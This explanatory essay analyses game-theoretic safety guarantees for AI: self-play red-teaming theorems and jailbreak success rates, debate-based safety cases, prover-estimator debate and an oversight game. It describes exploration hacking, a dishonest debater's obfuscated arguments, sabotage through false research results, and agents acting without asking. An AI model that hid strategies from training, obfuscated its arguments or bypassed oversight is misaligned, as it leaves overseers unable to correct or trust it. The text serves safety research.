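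A player can match the equilibrium's frequencies and still be easy to exploit if their choices are predictable from round to round. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far language models' choices are from equilibrium in four two-by-two games. It reports this pattern in the games with mixed equilibria.

Language models also get worse at computing equilibria as games grow. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on newly generated payoff tables so that it could not memorise the answers. It succeeded in 83% of games with three actions per player, even when extra text made the prompts as long as those for twelve-action games, but in only 7% of actual twelve-action games. Ordinary software solves games of that size easily, so the failure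 reflects the model's limits rather than the theoretical difficulty of finding equilibria in very large games.

Language models can also earn more by departing from equilibrium. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested thirteen models in one-shot games without communication, after telling each that the other players were the same model. In two-player games, two of the most advanced models consistently earned more than the Nash benchmark. Most of the downloadable models made only partial gains, and performance fell substantially in teams of four or more.

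One possible explanation is that these players did not treat their choices as independent. If two copies of a model played the advertising game and were certain to make the same choice, each would get $5 billion if neither advertised and $3 billion if both did. A player who expects its copy to switch when it does therefore has no reason to stay at the equilibrium, where both advertise.

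## Safety guarantees that assume AI training has reached an equilibrium

Developers who train AI systems against each other set the rules of the game, including who moves when, what each side sees and what earns a reward. They can therefore design a game whose equilibria are all safe and train the systems towards one, rather than use equilibrium to predict what players will do. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the aim as finding incentives and mechanisms that direct strategic AI agents to desirable equilibria.

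A safety argument of this kind needs a theorem that every equilibrium of the game is safe, and evidence that training has reached an equilibrium or come close enough to one. Researchers have proved several such theorems, but the evidence about training is much weaker.

### A defender that can always refuse

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single language model to play both sides of a red-teaming game. The attacker writes a prompt, the defender answers it, and a separate model acts as judge. In the idealised version of the game, the judge's score is −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. A bare refusal scores 0 because it is safe but useless. The defender is rewarded for a high score and the attacker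 for a low one, which makes the game zero-sum.

Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium no prompt has a negative expected score, which they interpret as meaning that the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof relies on the defender's ability to secure zero by refusing:

1. The defender could refuse everything and score 0. At an equilibrium it can't gain by switching, so it already averages at least 0 against the attacker's prompts.
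2. The attacker could send any one prompt every time. It can't gain by switching either, so no prompt has a lower average score than the attacker's current mix.
3. Every possible prompt therefore averages at least 0.

The second step is what makes the theorem attractive, because it covers prompts that the attacker never sends.

In practice, training can at best come close to an equilibrium. Suppose neither player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. The defender then averages at least −ε in the first step, and the second step can lower the score by another ε, so the defender's average score on any prompt is at least −2ε. If all safe answers to a harmful prompt score 0, the probability of an unsafe answer is at most 2ε. With ε at 0.01, this allows a 2% chance of an unsafe answer. At that rate, someone who tried such a prompt 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one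 unsafe answer.

### What the guarantee allows

Because the theorem concerns average scores, good answers can offset bad ones. Suppose the attacker's prompts lead to an average score of 0, and it never sends one particular prompt. At an exact equilibrium, the defender could answer that prompt unsafely 20% of the time if unsafe answers score −1 and its other answers to the prompt score 0.25, because 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.

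A defender that refuses everything can also be at an equilibrium, if the attacker sends only prompts that deserve a refusal. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues penalise the defender for refusing benign prompts, but this can make the equilibria less safe. Suppose the defender can't tell certain harmful prompts from benign ones. It gains one point if its response is harmless and loses one if it is harmful. It also gains one point for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses one for doing the opposite. In a simplified game where the attacker chooses which kind of prompt to send, the defender's scores are:

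| | Defender: refuse | Defender: answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker: harmful prompt | 2 | −2 |
| Attacker: benign prompt | 0 | 2 |

In the only equilibrium, the defender refuses two-thirds of the time and the attacker sends a harmful prompt one-third of the time. Both kinds of prompt average ⅔, well above zero, but the defender still gives harmful answers to a third of harmful prompts.

The guarantee also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a safe one, the defender may give that answer at an equilibrium. The attacker gets no reward for finding such mistakes.

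The actual training also includes rewards that aren't zero-sum. Both players earn a reward for formatting their reasoning and answer correctly, and the attacker earns one for preserving the intent of the request it rewrites. An attacker might then avoid a damaging prompt because using it would lose the attacker these rewards, so scores can fall below zero by as much as the attacker would lose. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a game in which the attacker's and defender's rewards need not be opposites. In that game, the second step of the proof fails because the attacker may have no incentive to find the prompt with the lowest score.

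Liu and colleagues respond by treating the added rewards as rules about which strategies are allowed. The theorem then holds against any attacker that follows the rules, but real attackers don't have to follow them. One of the rules also forbids the defender from refusing benign prompts, so the proof can no longer use a defender that refuses everything. A defender that refuses only harmful prompts could replace it, but only if it can tell which prompts are harmful.

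*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim. It uses subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the defender must give a best reply even to prompts the attacker never sends. Every answer the defender ever gives must then score at least 0, because otherwise a refusal would be better, and this rules out even rare bad answers. An approximate version also holds in the idealised game, where a defender within ε of its best score on every prompt answers unsafely with a probability of at most ε.

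But this theorem's stronger conclusion depends on a stronger assumption, that the defender already responds as well as possible to every prompt. The proof of safety doesn't use the attacker. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models, and they approximate it by training the attacker and defender in turn.

### How the trained models perform

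Wen and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. The table shows how often attacks succeeded:

| Attack | Original model | Method of Liu and colleagues | Method of Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful prompts (WildGuardTest) | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Disguised harmful prompts (WildJailbreak) | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| Automated search for text to add to a prompt (GCG) | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
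| Another automated attack (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |
| Conversations over several turns (X-Teaming) | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |

In the last row, an attack counts as successful if any of ten strategies works. Both methods make the model safer against every attack, but neither comes close to the theorem's conclusion that every answer is safe.

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the defender's answers to its own attacker became almost 100% harmless during training. Yet in their tests, the trained 7B model still answered 48.9% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts harmfully, down from 86.4%. If safe answers to these prompts score 0, the average score is −0.489. By the −2ε bound, at least one player could then have gained about 0.24 or more by switching strategy, which is far from an equilibrium of the idealised game.

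Training against an adaptive attacker still helps. For a 14B model, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 37.2% after self-play and 50.5% after similar training on fixed attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026), a paper on large-scale automated red-teaming, also reports that training against attackers that kept learning made defenders more robust than training against frozen ones. These test results are good reasons to use the method, but they don't depend on training reaching an equilibrium.

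### A safety case based on debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems argue about an answer, and a human who couldn't assess the whole answer judges a narrow point the systems disagree on. The researchers hoped that honesty would be the best strategy for both.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show to rely on this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It has four main claims:

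1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The first claim is about a global equilibrium, but training changes a network in small steps, so it may stop at a local equilibrium, where no small change would help either debater but a large one would. The developer therefore has to show that efficient debaters exist at a global equilibrium, that training has converged to a local one, and that this local equilibrium is approximately global.

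Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence that training reaches the equilibrium they need. A proof could establish that suitable debaters exist. Diminishing returns from training, along with outputs that look roughly reasonable, would suggest a local equilibrium. They argue that training can find the global equilibrium in a realistic time by citing a result about games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is too large for that. They have no good evidence that training avoids getting stuck at a poor local optimum.

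They expect the main problem to be exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain well-rewarded strategies so that training won't reinforce them. They call this expectation "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank. They also don't know how to rule out exploration hacking, which they call a major gap. The central bank that never tried low inflation also explored too little, but a model that does so on purpose would be harder to detect, because its rewards would level off just as they do at a real equilibrium.

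### Prover-estimator debate

The second claim requires a debate game in which equilibrium play is honest. In earlier versions of debate, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, which the opponent knows is wrong but can't refute because they can't find the error. For example, a debater might claim that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime, but finding its factors may be infeasible. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. The opponent knows that this is false for at least one range but can't say which, and so can't win.

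*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the prover's opponent, the estimator, an easier task. The prover divides its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim to debate further and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, it earns points in proportion to the size of the error, and the estimator loses the same number. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining question.

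Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't locate the flaw either, so it will probably pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If it does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains very little from obfuscation.

However, the estimator could also defeat a good argument by slightly lowering many probabilities. To prevent this, an honest prover needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most do. Overturning the claim requires errors in a quarter of the favourable studies.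 If a random quarter of them are wrong, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion certainly changes, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 essential steps is much less stable. An error at one random step always ruins the proof but gives each step only a 1% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 100.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees about the prover's average payoff. Let H be 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth to which the argument divides into subclaims.

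- On nearly all questions, an honest prover earns at least H on average against any estimator, if it has a stable argument and can answer the subclaims correctly.
- For every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to H times its share of correct answers, plus a small margin η. This estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover when each claim has few subclaims.

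The second guarantee doesn't require stability, so without a stable argument the method may be useless but shouldn't reward false answers.

The theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then gives a best reply. Under the theorem's conditions, the prover answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε in any approximate equilibrium of this kind with an error below εH. This standard is demanding even for small values of ρ and d. If ρ is 4 and d is 2, H is 1/64, so guaranteeing a probability above 95% requires an error below about 0.00016, on a scale where payoffs run from −1 to 1. With the same ρ and a d of 5, the error must be below about 0.0000024.

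Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer can tell from the prover's payoff whether training has succeeded. If H is 1/64, η is 0.0002 and the prover's payoff averages 0.015, the second guarantee implies that the prover is correct at least 64 × (0.015 − 0.0002), or about 95%, of the time. A much lower payoff would mean that training has failed or that the prover lacks a suitable argument.

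But this reading is valid only if the estimator is good enough, because a dishonest prover could do just as well against a weak one. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. Nobody can run the procedure it uses to build the estimator, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, because every step requires the true answers. So, as with Nash's theorem, the developer knows that a solution exists but not whether training will reach it.

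### Acting, asking and overseeing

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, propose a cooperative design. At each step, an AI agent has a proposed action and chooses to take it or ask the human. At the same time, the human chooses to trust or oversee the agent. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

Overman and Bayati's main theorem is that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the human doesn't lose. It assumes a potential game, possibly with many steps, in which each player's payoff is a shared potential plus a part that the player can't influence. If the agent switches from asking to acting, its gain equals the rise in the potential. The human's payoff changes by the same amount, plus any change in the human's separate part. The theorem also assumes that this last change is never negative, which means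 the human doesn't benefit simply because the agent asks more often.

These assumptions already require most of the alignment between the human and the agent. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, so that anything that benefits the agent benefits the human by definition. Overman and Bayati present the assumptions as specifications for a designer to meet. A designer can choose the rewards used in training, but the theorem doesn't show that the trained agent will pursue them in new situations. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the rewards differ. If each player's private reward is at most 0.1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the human could lose up to 40 when the agent gains by acting, compared with a penalty of 50 for a safety violation in one of their experiments.

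Even with identical rewards, the game can have a bad equilibrium. In that experiment, asking and overseeing each cost 0.1. If the proposed action is certain to be unsafe, both players receive:

| | Human: trust | Human: oversee |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: act | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent: ask | −50.1 | −0.2 |

It is a strict equilibrium for the agent to act and the human to trust, since neither can prevent the violation alone. Learners are unlikely to settle on this equilibrium, because asking is better for the agent as soon as the chance of oversight exceeds 0.2%. But if the action had only a 1% chance of causing a violation, asking would be better only if the chance of oversight exceeded 20%. An agent that rarely asks and a human who rarely oversees might then never learn to work together on such risks.

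The experiments started from favourable conditions. In a grid world where the agent's usual route crossed lava, both players began by intervening about half the time, and violations fell to zero. In a second experiment, two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model learned to handle tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, with one copy playing the human. The agent asked 99.4% of the time in risky situations and 3.9% of the time in safe ones. No people took part, so these results don't show how a busy or inattentive supervisor would behave.

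Private information can also lead players with identical rewards to a bad outcome. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that detects a broken shelf bracket. Taking the item would lose 840 on average, but the human operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is only a 30% chance of a hazard. Taking the item would gain 430 if there were no hazard, so she expects an average gain of 49 and would let the robot proceed even if it asked. Asking would reduce the reward by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot takes the item without asking, and the stack will probably topple. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it when it asked.

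### Why the average over training is not enough

Many convergence theorems for zero-sum games concern time-average play, but developers usually deploy the final model. In the earlier game where the defender can't tell harmful prompts from benign ones, suppose the defender starts by refusing 90% of prompts and the attacker makes a third of them harmful. Under the replicator dynamic, the refusal rate then swings between 90% and about 35% forever. It averages two-thirds, the equilibrium rate, but a developer who stopped training when the rate was lowest would deploy a model that gives harmful answers to about 65% of harmful prompts.

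Optimistic or regularised learning can make current play converge under the conditions described earlier. Liu and colleagues regularise with a small penalty for moving away from the original model, but don't claim that this guarantees convergence. Another option is to save many versions of the defender during training and use one at random for each conversation. This reproduces the average strategy, but it takes a lot of computing resources and relies on the game being zero-sum and on both players having had low regret.

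The debate safety case has a similar requirement. The agent keeps training during deployment, so its error rate could rise and fall. Buhl and colleagues' fourth claim depends on the number of harmful actions the agent can take before developers reset its data centre. A low average error rate over many periods between resets wouldn't rule out a dangerous number of errors in one of them.

### Testing with a freshly trained opponent

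A developer can test for equilibrium more directly by freezing the defender and training a new attacker against it. If the new attacker does much better than the old one, the players were not at an equilibrium. Training a new defender against the original attacker, now frozen, tests whether the defender could have improved. The larger of the two gains is a lower bound on ε, because a stronger replacement than the one training found might gain more.

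*No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) shows how to check carefully whether training has settled. In its game, an eavesdropper on a quantum communication channel and a detector take turns training against each other. The researchers measured how often the detector caught a freshly trained eavesdropper, and counted a run as settled if the standard deviation of this rate over the last three rounds was below five percentage points. They also trained five new eavesdroppers against the same frozen detector. If the detection rates for these five vary as much as the rates from round to round, any apparent cycling may just be noise from training the eavesdroppers.

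The choice of measure also matters. In *CHASE* (2026), an attacker and a defender trained for three rounds. A score for how harmful the results were fell from 0.47 to 0.22, even though the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76%, because the successful attacks became less useful to an attacker. The success rate alone would suggest that the defender was getting worse. On five attacks kept out of training, the defender's average harm score fell from 0.272 to 0.115, with smaller improvements each round. The shrinking improvements could mean that training was approaching an equilibrium, or that the attacker had stopped finding new kinds of attack.

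Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. This can reveal a defender that beats the latest attacker but has forgotten how to handle an earlier one. They concluded that the game gradually stabilised and reached an equilibrium. However, all these attackers came from the same training process, and AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded against the trained 7B defender 55% of the time. GCG succeeded only 11% of the time against the same model, so a developer who tested only with GCG would have badly underestimated how vulnerable the model was.

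A new attacker can miss weaknesses for other reasons. If the same judge rewards it, it won't look for harmful answers that the judge rates as safe. A capable model may also avoid the best attacks on purpose, which is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues suggest training the estimator further against a fixed prover and checking whether the prover's reward falls, but this test depends on the estimator exploring properly. Rare failures also take many trials to find. After 30,000 safe answers in a row to one prompt, the failure rate for that prompt could still be as high as about one in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

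Training a new opponent also can't reveal that the players have reached the wrong equilibrium. In the Oversight Game, suppose the agent always acts and the human always trusts. A newly trained agent would gain nothing by asking a human who never oversees, and a newly trained human would gain nothing by overseeing an agent that never asks. The test would correctly detect an equilibrium, although both players would be far better off if they changed together. To find this problem, the developer would have to retrain both players from different starting points or measure safety directly.
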